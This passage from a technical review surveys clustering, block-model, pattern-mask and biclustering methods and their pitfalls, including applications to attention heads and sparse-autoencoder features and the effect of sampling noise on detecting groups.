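The older Louvain algorithm has no second step. Traag and colleagues showed that it can therefore produce groups whose parts are not connected to each other. Suppose only one unit joins the two halves of a group. If that unit moves to another group, the halves may stay together because no other unit improves the score by moving alone. Louvain then turns the whole group into one point and can no longer split it. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

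The effect on modularity can be small. On a graph with 317,080 points, the highest score was 0.826 with Louvain and 0.839 with Leiden. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that each group is internally connected.

Leiden guarantees that its groups are connected and that merging two of them would not improve the score. If it runs for long enough, moving any part of a group elsewhere would not improve the score either. The partition may still not be the best one, since maximising modularity is NP-hard. Leiden also makes some choices at random, so it can return different groups on each run.

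### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model describes how groups could have produced a graph. Each unit belongs to a group, and the probability of a link between two units depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means finding the groups and probabilities that make the observed links most likely. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 when units $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, and $p_{g_ig_j}$ is the probability of a link between their groups, the fit maximises

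$$\sum_{i<j}\left[a_{ij}\log p_{g_ig_j}+(1-a_{ij})\log(1-p_{g_ig_j})\right]$$

The groups in a block model don't need to have many links inside them. For example, features for different currency symbols might rarely fire together but often fire with the same number features. A block model could group the currency features because they have the same pattern of links, whereas a method that maximizes modularity would tend to put them with the number features. But a basic block model may also group units just because they have many links. Degree-corrected versions reduce this problem by giving each unit its own overall tendency to form links.

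In the basic version, the user sets the number of groups. The user can't choose this number by maximizing the likelihood, because splitting a group never makes the best fit worse.

### Choosing the number of blocks

For spectral clustering, the eigenvalues can suggest how many groups to use. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues may indicate the number of groups. These are the eigenvalues of the ordinary Laplacian for three of the earlier examples:

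| Features | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two topics | 0, 0.6, 2.7 (four times) | after the second |
| Three topics | 0, 0.9, 0.9, 3.0 (six times) | after the third |
| Temperatures | 0, 1.72, 3.00, 3.44, 3.80, 4.04 | after the first |

The rule gives the right number of groups in each case, including a single group for the temperatures. But a program that requires at least two groups would use the next-largest gap and divide the temperatures in two. With noisy data, there may be no clear gap.

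Block models can use description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the groups and then the links. More groups make the links shorter to describe but the groups longer. As an example, draw a link between two features if their similarity is above 0.5. One simple code gives each feature's group, then the number of links within each group and between each pair of groups, and finally which pairs of features have those links. It needs this many bits:

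| Features | One group | Two groups of three | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and recipe | 16.3 | 13.3 | 30.5 |
| Temperatures | 16.3 | 19.7 | 30.5 |

The shortest description has two groups for the topics and one for the temperatures. But choosing the shortest description can still create a false boundary. If a band contains 100 features, each linked to the nearest ten on either side, describing it as one group takes about 3,500 bits, and describing it as two halves takes about 2,800. The two-group description is shorter because it correctly records that distant features have no links, even though the place where it divides the band is arbitrary.

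### Co-activation modules in single-cell models

Kendiukhov found the 141 modules in Geneformer by linking the features in each layer according to their PMI and running Leiden at a resolution of 1.0. He associated the six modules in the first layer with cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's internal skeleton. In scGPT, another single-cell model, the same procedure found 76 modules across 12 layers.

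The modules covered 96.0% to 99.5% of active features in each Geneformer layer. Kendiukhov argues that this is not trivial because random firing would produce a connected graph without distinct groups, but coverage doesn't measure how distinct the groups are. Leiden assigns every feature to a group, and in the first layer a feature had about 194 links on average. Almost any feature with links would therefore end up in a module, whether the graph had clear groups, a gradual band or no large-scale pattern.

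Checking whether the modules are more than a product of the algorithm requires a null model, which is randomised data that keeps some properties of the real data but has no groups. Kendiukhov used one for the links but reports none for the modules. He kept a link only if its PMI exceeded a threshold that shuffled data would pass less than 0.1% of the time. With 10.6 million possible pairs in the first layer, that allows about 10,600 accidental links, or around 2% of the 446,324 he found. Most of the links are therefore probably real, but real links don't have to form separate groups, and partitioning methods can find groups even in random graphs.

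Kendiukhov also checked whether features with no known biological meaning shared a module with features that had one. Between 95% and 98.5% of them did. He acknowledges that with so few modules this "may be nearly unavoidable". A typical module has more than 500 features, about half of them with a known meaning, so even random modules of this size would give a figure close to 100%.

The number of modules is also hard to interpret. Geneformer's layers had 7.8 on average and scGPT's had 6.3, although Geneformer's dictionaries were more than twice as large. Kendiukhov concludes that the number depends more on biology than on the model. The numbers could also be similar partly because he used the same resolution for both models. He reports no results at other resolutions, which could show whether these modules stay intact or split.

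### Fitting a chosen pattern

Partitioning methods assume that the matrix contains blocks. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, instead lets the user choose a pattern and measures how closely the matrix can match it. The pattern is a mask, a table of the same size as the matrix that marks which cells may have large values. It can show blocks, a band or an arrowhead, which has one bright row, one bright column and a bright diagonal. The pattern distance is the smallest possible sum of squared values outside the mask:

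$$d_M(A)=\min_{\pi,\sigma}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{outside}\,M}\left(A^{\pi,\sigma}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $A^{\pi,\sigma}$ is the matrix with its rows in order $\pi$ and its columns in order $\sigma$. The user decides how many blocks the mask has and how large they are.

Finding the row and column orders together is hard, but finding one is easy if the other stays fixed. With the rows fixed, the penalty for putting a column in a given position doesn't depend on where the other columns go. Choosing the positions is then a linear assignment problem, like assigning six workers to six jobs, one each, at the lowest total cost, and standard software solves it exactly. Ermakov's algorithm reorders the columns this way, then the rows, and repeats.

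For the legal and recipe features in alternating order, a mask with two blocks of three leaves a total of 5.22 outside the blocks. With the rows fixed, column L1 contributes 0.66 to this total if it is in the first block and 1.65 if it is in the second. The best assignment of columns puts all the legal columns in the first block and reduces the total to 4.68. Reordering the rows then reduces it to 0.18, which comes entirely from the similarities of 0.1 between topics.

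For a similarity matrix, whose rows and columns share one order, the algorithm picks the best single order it has found, then swaps pairs of units as long as this improves the fit. The swapping takes about 7 seconds for 1,000 units, and the time grows with the cube of the number of units, so a dictionary of 131,072 features could take around half a year.

The algorithm can get stuck in an order that neither step improves. Ermakov proved that finding the exact distance is NP-hard even for two blocks. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph into two equal halves while breaking as few links as possible. Ermakov adds large values to the diagonal to force the rows and columns to divide in the same way. The pattern distance is then twice the number of broken links, so a fast method for computing it would also solve the graph problem. The arrowhead is much easier when rows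 and columns share one order, because one can try each unit as the hub.

### Separating blocks from hubs

A hub or a general tendency for all units to be similar can hide blocks. Ermakov therefore also splits a matrix into two parts. One part has values only inside the mask. The other has low rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few simple tables, each made by multiplying one list of numbers by another. The algorithm starts by fitting the mask and then alternates between three steps:

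1. It subtracts the current low-rank part and copies the remaining values inside the mask into the pattern part.
2. It subtracts the pattern part and finds the best low-rank approximation of what remains.
3. It looks for a better order and keeps it only if the fit improves.

Ermakov tried this on the friendship network of a karate club that split into two factions. With a low-rank part made of one simple table, the method recovered the factions exactly. The low-rank part mostly described the two faction leaders, who were hubs. The block mask alone reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.77, and spectral clustering reached 0.88. On the other three social and sports networks Ermakov tested, at least one other method did as well or better.

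Reordering can make almost any mask fit to some extent, because the algorithm can move large values into it. To measure this effect, Ermakov repeated the analysis with random masks that had the same number of marked cells. He planted patterns in artificial 200-by-200 matrices, added noise as strong as the pattern, and measured how well each method recovered the original values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing that every value is zero.

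| Planted pattern | Low-rank only | Correct mask and low-rank part | Random mask and low-rank part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Four blocks | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Arrowhead | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The correct mask was clearly better in every case. But for the band, a random mask unrelated to the planted pattern did about two-thirds as well. A good fit after reordering is therefore weak evidence for a pattern unless one compares it with the fit of a random mask.

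### When a better score gives a worse partition

Ermakov also tested the block mask on graphs of 500 units with four planted groups of equal size and an average of 16 links per unit. For these graphs, fitting the mask is the same as finding the most likely groups under a simple block model. The table shows the adjusted Rand index between the planted groups and those each method found. Group strength is scaled so that 1 is the theoretical detection threshold. The Bethe Hessian is a matrix used for spectral clustering of graphs with few links.

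| Group strength | Bethe Hessian | Leiden | Block mask, random start | Block mask, Bethe Hessian start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 1.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a strength of 1.3, the block mask with a random start removed 33% of the links outside the blocks, compared with 24% for the Bethe Hessian partition. Its partition was better by the mask's own score, but its groups were much less accurate, with an index of 0.22 against 0.43. In a sparse graph with weak groups, chance arrangements of links can give a wrong division a higher score than the true one, and a thorough search may find such a division. A higher score is therefore not a good reason to prefer one partition over another when groups are weak.

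The comparison slightly favours the block mask, because it was given the correct group sizes, while Leiden had to find both the number of groups and their sizes. When two of the planted groups were twice as large as the other two, the score of the mask with equal blocks fell from 0.82 to 0.49 at a strength of 1.6. The mask scored 0.84 with the correct sizes and 0.65 with sizes estimated by spectral clustering.

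### Patterns in attention heads

Ermakov then used masks to classify attention heads in the language models GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each passage of text, an attention head produces a matrix that shows how much each token draws on itself and on each earlier token. The rows and columns are tokens, so a block here is a group of tokens rather than neurons or features.

He compared every matrix with nine masks, including bands, arrowheads and two to four blocks. Masks with more marked cells fit more easily, so his score penalises them. The best-scoring mask became the label for that head and passage. The method always returns one of the available masks, even if none is right. In the earlier tests on artificial matrices, it often chose a broader mask than the planted one, and it correctly identified the three-block pattern in fewer than half of cases.

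On 20 Wikipedia passages of about 512 tokens, the arrowhead was the most common label, given to 69% of cases in GPT-2, 67% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. It corresponds to an attention sink, a single token that receives a lot of attention from the others. Block labels were most common in the first three or four layers of each model, and arrowheads in nearly all later layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last two layers returned to two blocks.

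Most of the block labels came from heads that attend to a wide range of nearby tokens, which produces a broad band. The widest band mask reached only four tokens to each side, so a block mask fitted better. The block labels therefore don't show that these heads divide the text into groups. Block and band labels also varied more between passages than arrowhead labels did. Heads whose usual label was not the arrowhead received that label on between 64% and 74% of passages, compared with at least 96% for arrowhead heads.

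Tokens already have a natural order, so Ermakov checked whether reordering them changed the results. It changed 3.5% of the labels in GPT-2, 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 23.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of arrowheads rose from 61% to 80%. Nearly all the difference in Qwen2.5-7B came from five passages in which the sink was not the first token. In the original order, fewer than 2% of cases in these passages had the arrowhead label, because the mask places the hub first. Reordering mainly made the label independent of the sink's position, which one could also do by trying each token as the hub.

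## Grouping features and inputs at once

A similarity matrix can't show on which inputs a group of features acts together, because each entry summarises all the inputs. Biclustering keeps this information by working on the table from which the matrix was computed, with features as rows and inputs as columns. *Biclustering data analysis* describes biclustering as a local model. It can group rows that are similar in only some columns, whereas ordinary clustering compares rows across every column.

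### Agreement on a tenth of the inputs

Suppose two features each fire in half of 1,000 passages, 100 of which are contracts. The features always fire together on the contracts but are unrelated on the other 900 passages.

| Passages | Number | First feature fires | Second feature fires | Both fire | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Other text | 900 | 450 | 450 | 225 | 0 |
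| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 0.1 |

The two features agree perfectly on contracts, but their phi overall is only 0.1. If all the features in a dictionary of 10,000 fired as often as these two, about 50,000 unrelated pairs would have a phi at least this high by chance, so this pair would not stand out in any ordering of the similarity matrix.

Someone who already suspected that contracts mattered could calculate phi on contracts alone. Winnicki and colleagues did much the same when they built their similarities from a single biology textbook. Biclustering is for cases where nobody knows in advance which inputs to choose.

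The features' unrelated firing on text other than contracts dilutes the correlation. If neither feature fired on any other text, phi over the 1,000 passages would still be 1, and ordinary clustering would find the pair. Biclustering should therefore help most with units that are active in many contexts, such as polysemantic neurons, and least with features that fire only on one narrow topic.

It also relaxes two rules of partitioning. A unit can belong to several biclusters, and it can belong to none.

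### Hartigan's direct clustering

Hartigan's 1972 method divides the whole table into rectangular blocks whose values are as constant as possible. It starts with the table as one block. At each step it splits the rows or columns of one block in two, choosing the split that most reduces the squared deviations of the cells from their block's average.

For example, two legal features might each have an activation of 8 on two contracts and 0 on two menus, while two recipe features each have an activation of 4 on the menus and 0 on the contracts. The squared deviations add up to 176. Separating the legal features from the recipe features reduces the total to 160. Splitting the legal rows into contracts and menus reduces it to 32, and splitting the recipe rows in the same way reduces it to 0.

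The user has to set the number of blocks, since a table with one block per cell always has a total of 0. The method can also get stuck at the first split. If the recipe features had an activation of 8 on the menus, every row and every column would have the same average, and no first split would reduce the total, even though the pattern would be just as easy to see.

### Cheng and Church's mean squared residue

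Yizong Cheng and George Church brought biclustering to gene data in 2000 with *Biclustering of Expression Data*. They looked for one submatrix at a time and allowed its rows to have different levels, as long as they rose and fell together. Their score for a set of rows $I$ and a set of columns $J$ is the mean squared residue:

$$H(I,J)=\frac{1}{|I|\,|J|}\sum_{i\in I,\,j\in J}\left(a_{ij}-a_{iJ}-a_{Ij}+a_{IJ}\right)^2$$

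Here $a_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$, $a_{iJ}$ is the average of row $i$ over the chosen columns, $a_{Ij}$ is the average of column $j$ over the chosen rows, and $a_{IJ}$ is the average of the whole submatrix. The expression in brackets is the part of a cell's value that its row and column averages don't explain. $H$ is 0 if every row follows the same pattern, shifted up or down by a constant.

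The algorithm starts with the full table and repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest average squared residue. This table shows four features on four passages, with those averages in the margins:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.25 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| **C** | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.25 |
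| **D** | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11.25 |
| **Column's average** | 10.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 2.25 | $H$ = 4.25 |

Feature D has the largest value, so it is deleted first, and $H$ falls to 0.67. Passage 4 now has the largest average, 2.0, and deleting it reduces $H$ to 0. On the three remaining passages, B is always 1 above A, and C is always 2 above B.

But B and C also match perfectly on all four passages, so they form another bicluster with an $H$ of 0, which the greedy deletions never reach. A low residue therefore doesn't mean that the selected rows and columns are the only good choice, or the best one.

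With real data, the user sets a limit above 0, and deletion stops once $H$ is below it. The algorithm then adds back any rows and columns that fit, including rows that show the pattern upside down. To find another bicluster, it overwrites the first with random numbers and starts again. Cheng and Church published 100 biclusters from a yeast data set and another 100 from a human data set with 4,026 genes and 96 conditions. *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques* (Padilha and Campello, 2017) points out that the overwriting can damage any other bicluster that shares cells with the first.

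A table of SAE activations would cause a more basic problem, because a block of zeros also has a residue of 0. Suppose two of ten features have an activation of 5 on the same two of ten passages, and every other cell is 0. The rows of the active features have an average squared residue of 2.56, compared with 0.16 for the other rows. The algorithm therefore removes the activity first and returns a block where nothing fires. Cheng and Church also considered how much each row varies, to avoid flat biclusters, but the deletions still tend to remove strong activity on a quiet background. Padilha and Campello found the same weakness in artificial gene data, where the method failed to recover blocks of high values.

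### Spectral co-clustering and checkerboards

*Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) treats a table of words and documents as a graph with words on one side and documents on the other. For a neural network, the two sides are features and inputs, and each link's weight is the feature's activation on that input. The aim is to divide the graph while cutting as little weight as possible, the same problem that spectral clustering approximately solves for a similarity matrix.

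The method first divides each cell by the square root of its row total times its column total:

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{r_i\,c_j}}$$

It then computes the singular vectors of the new table, which come in pairs. In each pair, $\mathbf{u}$ has one number per row and $\mathbf{v}$ has one per column, and they satisfy $\tilde A\mathbf{v}=\sigma\mathbf{u}$ and $\tilde A^{T}\mathbf{u}=\sigma\mathbf{v}$. The pair with the largest $\sigma$ reflects only the totals, so the next pair gives the division.

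| | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **L2** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **R1** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **R2** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Every row and column adds up to 10, so the entries of the new table are 0.4 and 0.1. Its second pair of singular vectors has $\sigma=0.6$. Up to scale, $\mathbf{u}$ is 1 for the legal features and −1 for the recipe features, and $\mathbf{v}$ is 1 for the contracts and −1 for the menus. Features and inputs with the same sign belong to the same group.

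When the totals differ, the method divides each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by the square root of the corresponding total. Two features with the same pattern then get the same number even if one is three times as active as the other. To find more than two groups, it uses several pairs of singular vectors as coordinates and runs k-means on the features and inputs together.

Each feature and each input belongs to exactly one group, and each group of features has its own inputs. This is too rigid for some patterns. For example, features for formal style might be active on both contracts and research papers, while features for legal terms are active only on contracts.

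Yuval Kluger and colleagues published a variant in 2003 that looks for a checkerboard, in which every group of features has a typical level of activity on every group of inputs. It works in three steps:

1. It rescales the rows and columns over and over until all rows have the same total and all columns have the same total.
2. It computes the singular vectors and looks for ones that take only a few distinct values, since these correspond to groups.
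3. It clusters the rows with the left singular vectors and the columns with the right ones.

The rescaling in step 1, called bistochastization, removes differences in overall activity between features and between inputs. *Context Specific and Differential Gene Co-expression Networks via Bayesian Biclustering* uses it to run the spectral method in a comparison of six algorithms. It may fail on SAE activations because some tables with many zeros can't be rescaled to equal totals.

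Dhillon, Mallela and Modha (2003), in *Information-Theoretic Co-clustering*, also allowed different numbers of row and column groups. Their algorithm alternates between regrouping the rows and regrouping the columns so that the grouped table keeps as much as possible of the information that words give about documents. They report that it works well on sparse, high-dimensional tables, and SAE activations are also sparse and high-dimensional.

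### Plaid models and overlap

A plaid model describes the table as a sum of layers, each of which affects only some rows and columns:

$$a_{ij}\approx\mu_0+\sum_k\left(\mu_k+\alpha_{ik}+\beta_{jk}\right)\rho_{ik}\,\kappa_{jk}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the background level. The indicator $\rho_{ik}$ is 1 if row $i$ belongs to layer $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_{jk}$ does the same for column $j$. Within layer $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average level, and $\alpha_{ik}$ and $\beta_{jk}$ allow for differences between rows and between columns. A single layer therefore has a mean squared residue of 0.

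Where layers overlap, their values add up. Suppose a legal layer adds 5 to the features "clause" and "loan" on a lease and a mortgage, and a financial layer adds 7 to "loan" and "interest" on the mortgage and a bank statement:

| | Lease | Mortgage | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clause** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Loan** | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| **Interest** | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The plaid model assigns "loan" to both topics and models the 12 as 5 + 7, whereas a partition would have to assign the word to only one topic. *Bayesian biclustering of gene expression data* uses artificial tables like this, with two overlapping groups whose average levels are near 5 and 7.

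Programs usually fit the layers one at a time, each to whatever the earlier layers leave unexplained, so a poor early layer can distort the later ones. The assumption that effects add up may also be wrong for a neural network, where a feature that belongs to two groups might be no more active when both are present than when only one is.

### Results on planted groups and gene data

Padilha and Campello compared 17 algorithms on 4,080 artificial tables and 62 real gene data sets. Most of the artificial tables had 500 rows, 200 or 250 columns and between one and five planted biclusters, typically of 50 rows by 50 columns. The researchers first tried the algorithms on six kinds of pattern, such as constant values, shifted rows and plaid layers. They then tested each algorithm only on the patterns it recovered well, or on its best pattern if it recovered none well.

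The table shows whether each method did well at every level of each difficulty. Bimax searches a matrix of zeros and ones for submatrices that contain only ones. SAMBA treats the data matrix as a graph, like Dhillon's method, and looks for groups of genes and conditions in which every gene is linked to every condition.

| Method | Noise | Number of groups | Equal overlap in rows and columns | Unequal overlap | Group size |
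|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Church | no | no | no | no | no |
| Plaid | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Checkerboard | yes | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Bimax | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SAMBA | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

None of the 17 algorithms did well on all five. The plaid model allows overlap but did not handle it reliably, partly because it tends to return heavily overlapping groups whether or not the planted groups overlap heavily. Bimax handled overlap best, but it was given the correct number of rows and columns for each group, which nobody would know for a real network.

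For the real data, Padilha and Campello checked whether the genes in a bicluster shared a known biological function more often than chance would predict. This was true of all 146 biclusters from the plaid model, 38% of the 5,000 from the checkerboard method and 20% of the 2,700 from Cheng and Church's. The plaid model found no biclusters in two of the 27 data sets used for this check, which makes its 100% rate less impressive.

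Nicholls and Wallace (2021), in *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, tested eight algorithms on harder artificial data. They planted between 5 and 400 biclusters, usually 20, and many overlapped. To measure accuracy, they paired each planted bicluster with a recovered one and divided the number of cells the pairs shared by the number covered by either set, so a perfect score is 1. The best algorithm, SSLB (Spike-and-Slab Lasso Biclustering), averaged 0.366 in their results table but 0.336 in their text. The plaid model averaged 0.145.

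These scores are low even though the researchers gave most of the algorithms the true number of biclusters and the rest a slight overestimate. Accuracy generally fell with larger tables and more biclusters, and most algorithms recovered small biclusters worse than large ones. A dictionary with thousands of features probably contains many small groups, so these results are more relevant to it than tests with five groups or fewer.

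Repeated runs on the same real data also gave different results. Two runs of SSLB had an average similarity of only 0.283 on the accuracy scale. The plaid model and two methods based on nonnegative matrix factorisation were more consistent, scoring between 0.52 and 0.61.

In the most recent comparison, Long, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their algorithm, NoiBic, against 12 others. For each pair of genes, NoiBic ranks the samples by activity and looks for the longest list of samples that appear in the same order for both. It lets samples with nearly equal values swap places, so small errors don't break the list. It then expands the best pairs into biclusters by adding rows and columns.

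NoiBic did best in most of the simulations, and its lead increased with noise and overlap. RecBic, another method based on rankings, did better on some tables with little noise. Bulk data sets measure gene activity in many cells together. Of the six tested, NoiBic had the highest score for known gene functions on the three with relatively many samples. It also generally did best at separating known cell types in nine single-cell data sets. Comparisons by a method's own developers tend to favour that method. All three of these studies also used gene data or simulations of it.

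### From gene tables to activation tables

Gene data and neural network activations share some properties. Genes have several roles, as do polysemantic neurons, and an input can involve several topics, so methods that allow overlap are attractive for both. Single-cell data, like SAE activations, also contain many zeros. But a ranking method such as NoiBic gets little information from a feature that is off on nearly every input, because the zeros tie. Long and colleagues optionally filled in missing gene activity before running NoiBic. In an SAE, a zero means the feature is off, so filling it in would add false activity.

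Activation tables are also much larger. Padilha and Campello's running-time tests went up to 32,000 rows and 200 columns. The tests in *CAdir*, a 2026 method for clustering cells and genes together, use up to 600,000 cells but only 2,000 genes. A dictionary of 131,072 features on a million inputs gives a table with 131 billion entries, but if 50 features fire on each input, only 50 million of them are nonzero. Spectral co-clustering can work from the nonzero entries alone, which makes it one of the more practical choices at this scale.

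A few strong differences between inputs can hide weaker patterns. Nicholls and Wallace tested biclustering algorithms on data from mice that each lacked one of 106 genes, with samples from up to seven tissues. The algorithms easily grouped samples by tissue but rarely grouped samples from different tissues that lacked the same gene. In a language model, the difference between English and Chinese, or between prose and code, could dominate in the same way. Analysing each kind of text separately would avoid this but would miss groups of features that act across several kinds.

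The check against known gene functions has no good counterpart for SAE features. Biologists compiled the lists of gene functions largely from other experiments, so a match is independent evidence. Descriptions of SAE features usually come from reading the inputs on which the features fire. If a bicluster contains features labelled "legal" and inputs that are contracts, the labels and the bicluster both come from the same activations, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the grouping is meaningful.

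Labels for inputs are more useful. Padilha and Campello compared groups of tumour samples with known cancer types, and researchers could likewise compare groups of passages with their language, source or subject. For each missing gene in the mouse data, Nicholls and Wallace looked for the bicluster that best matched the affected samples and checked whether its genes shared a pathway with the missing one. The best algorithms succeeded for about 45% of the missing genes. Researchers could run a similar check on a network by switching off a feature, which is much easier than breeding a mouse without a gene.

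### Uses on neural networks

The clearest application to a neural network comes from chemistry. *Patch seriation to visualize data and model parameters* (Lasfar and Tóth, 2023) describes a method that orders rows and columns together so that similar values form local patches. Unlike the biclustering algorithms above, it returns only an ordering, so the reader has to judge where a patch ends.

For each cell, the method calculates a local similarity, $s_{ij}$. This compares row $i$ with the rows directly above and below it, using only column $j$ and its two neighbours. A value of 1 means that the rows are identical there. The method then searches for the row and column orders with the highest patch score:

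$$P=\sum_{i,j}2\left(s_{ij}\,s_{i+1,j}\right)^q+\sum_{i,j}2\left(s_{ij}\,s_{i,j+1}\right)^q$$

The products favour orders that place high local similarities next to each other. Lasfar and Tóth set $q$ to 2 or 3, and higher values tend to give smaller, more compact patches. The search works like simulated annealing and tries one to five million swaps of rows or columns, which takes a few minutes on a PC.

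Patch seriation was tested on an artificial table with 50 rows and 20 columns, made up of four groups of ten rows plus ten random rows. The rows within each group agreed on only five columns. In more than a third of runs, patch seriation ordered the columns perfectly and kept the rows in four groups or slightly more. Other seriation methods broke the rows into between 14 and 33 pieces. The researchers had designed the table around the kind of pattern they wanted to find, but measuring similarity over all columns does dilute patterns of this kind.

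Lasfar and Tóth then trained small networks to predict the flash point of chemicals, which is the lowest temperature at which their vapour can ignite. They show nine networks, each with four, six or eight hidden neurons and one of three activation functions. When they reordered the weights between the 26 input variables and the hidden neurons, the networks with four hidden neurons and those with the logistic activation function showed clear patches. Some of the large weights linked single neurons to chemical groups containing fluorine, oxygen or nitrogen.

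Lasfar and Tóth also ordered 80 test molecules together with the four hidden neurons of one network, based on how strongly each molecule drove each neuron. The heat map shows groups of molecules that affect the same neurons. But this example hardly tests the method's ability to find local agreement, because four neurons have only 12 orders, counting an order and its reverse as one, and a window of three covers most of the neurons. Lasfar and Tóth judged the results by eye and did not switch off any neurons to check their roles. The largest tables they ordered had about 600 rows and 150 columns, and they note that heat maps become less useful for large data sets.

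Direct applications of biclustering to SAE activations appear to be very rare, though two recent papers come close. One, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), clusters tokens in context by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. It reports 510 clusters from a small language model, Pythia-14M, and compares them with SAE features from a larger one, Pythia-70M. A feature matches a cluster if it is active on at least 80% of the cluster's members, and 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

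This pairs groups of inputs with features, but the features play no part in forming the groups. The 80% rule also sets no limit on how often a feature fires outside the cluster, so a feature that is almost always active would match every cluster. The features in two of the paper's examples are clearly not like this. One is active on 93.3% of its cluster and 4.3% of other text, and the other is active on 90% of its cluster and 0.2% of other text.

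*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE as a clustering method. The SAE's dictionary is small, with one feature for each kind of reasoning step the researchers expect to find. Only a few features can be active on any one sentence, so each feature defines a group of sentences, and the groups can overlap.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is closely related to biclustering. Nicholls and Wallace explain that most of the biclustering algorithms they tested approximate a table of samples by genes as a product of two sparse tables, one for samples and one for genes. An SAE similarly approximates a table of inputs by neurons as a product of two tables. Its feature activations are sparse, so each feature selects a set of inputs, but its decoder directions usually involve nearly all the neurons, so the feature doesn't select a set of neurons. If the SAE were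 trained to make its decoder directions sparse too, every feature would be a bicluster of neurons and inputs.

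## How noise hides or scrambles real blocks

The legal and recipe features are easy to group because their similarities are exact. In practice, researchers estimate similarities from a limited number of inputs, and the errors can hide a real group completely or scatter its members along an ordering. How much data researchers need to find a group depends mainly on its size and how similar its members are.

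### Sampling error

If two features are unrelated, their correlation over $T$ independent inputs typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 1,000 inputs this standard error is 0.032. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so the largest correlation will be about 4.7 standard errors, or 0.15, even if no two features are related.

Suppose 11 of the features form a real group in which every pair has a true correlation of 0.1. About half of the group's 55 pairs will have a measured correlation above 0.1, but so will about 390 unrelated pairs. Most of the strongest correlations will therefore be due to chance.

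Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and reducing the largest chance correlation to 0.05 takes about 9,000 inputs. The inputs should also be independent. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to activate the same features, so 9,000 of them carry less information than 9,000 tokens from different documents.

Correlations between rarely firing features take far more data to estimate. Suppose two features each fire on one token in 10,000 and have a true phi of 0.1, so they fire together on about one token in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no joint firings, in which case the features would look unrelated. A million tokens would contain about ten joint firings, give or take three, which is enough to estimate phi to within about 0.03. For features that are active most of the time, 1,000 inputs give the same accuracy.

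The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rule can also be misleading when features are rare. Two unrelated features that each fire exactly once in 10,000 tokens have a phi of 1 if they fire on the same token, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.01, as the rule predicts, but no pair has a phi near 0.01.

### The noise bulk

Many weak correlations can add up to a clear signal in the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, even if none of them stands out individually. With unlimited data, the correlation matrix of unrelated features would have only eigenvalues of 1. With $p$ features and $T$ inputs, the eigenvalues spread out between

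$$(1-\sqrt{c})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{c})^2, \qquad c=\frac{p}{T}$$

This range is the noise bulk, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues are distributed within it. For 1,000 features and 1,000 inputs, the bulk runs from 0 to 4. With 100,000 inputs, it runs only from 0.81 to 1.21.

A group of $k$ features with a mutual correlation of $\rho$ has a true eigenvalue of $\ell = 1+(k-1)\rho$. The corresponding eigenvector is the same for every member of the group and zero for all other features. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved for one kind of random data that such a group changes the largest measured eigenvalue only if $\ell$ is greater than $1+\sqrt{c}$. The measured eigenvalue is then close to

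$$\ell+\frac{c\,\ell}{\ell-1}$$

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk. *Data Field Theory* (2026) notes that the eigenvectors there are spread over all the units, so they don't identify any group.

For 1,000 features and 1,000 inputs, the threshold is 2. The group of 11 has an eigenvalue of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0, exactly at the threshold, so the leading eigenvector contains almost no information about the group. The table shows the effect of adding more inputs. Overlap is the squared cosine between the leading measured eigenvector and the group's true eigenvector, where 1 is a perfect match. The values are theoretical limits for large matrices.

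| Inputs | Upper edge of the bulk | Group's measured eigenvalue | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
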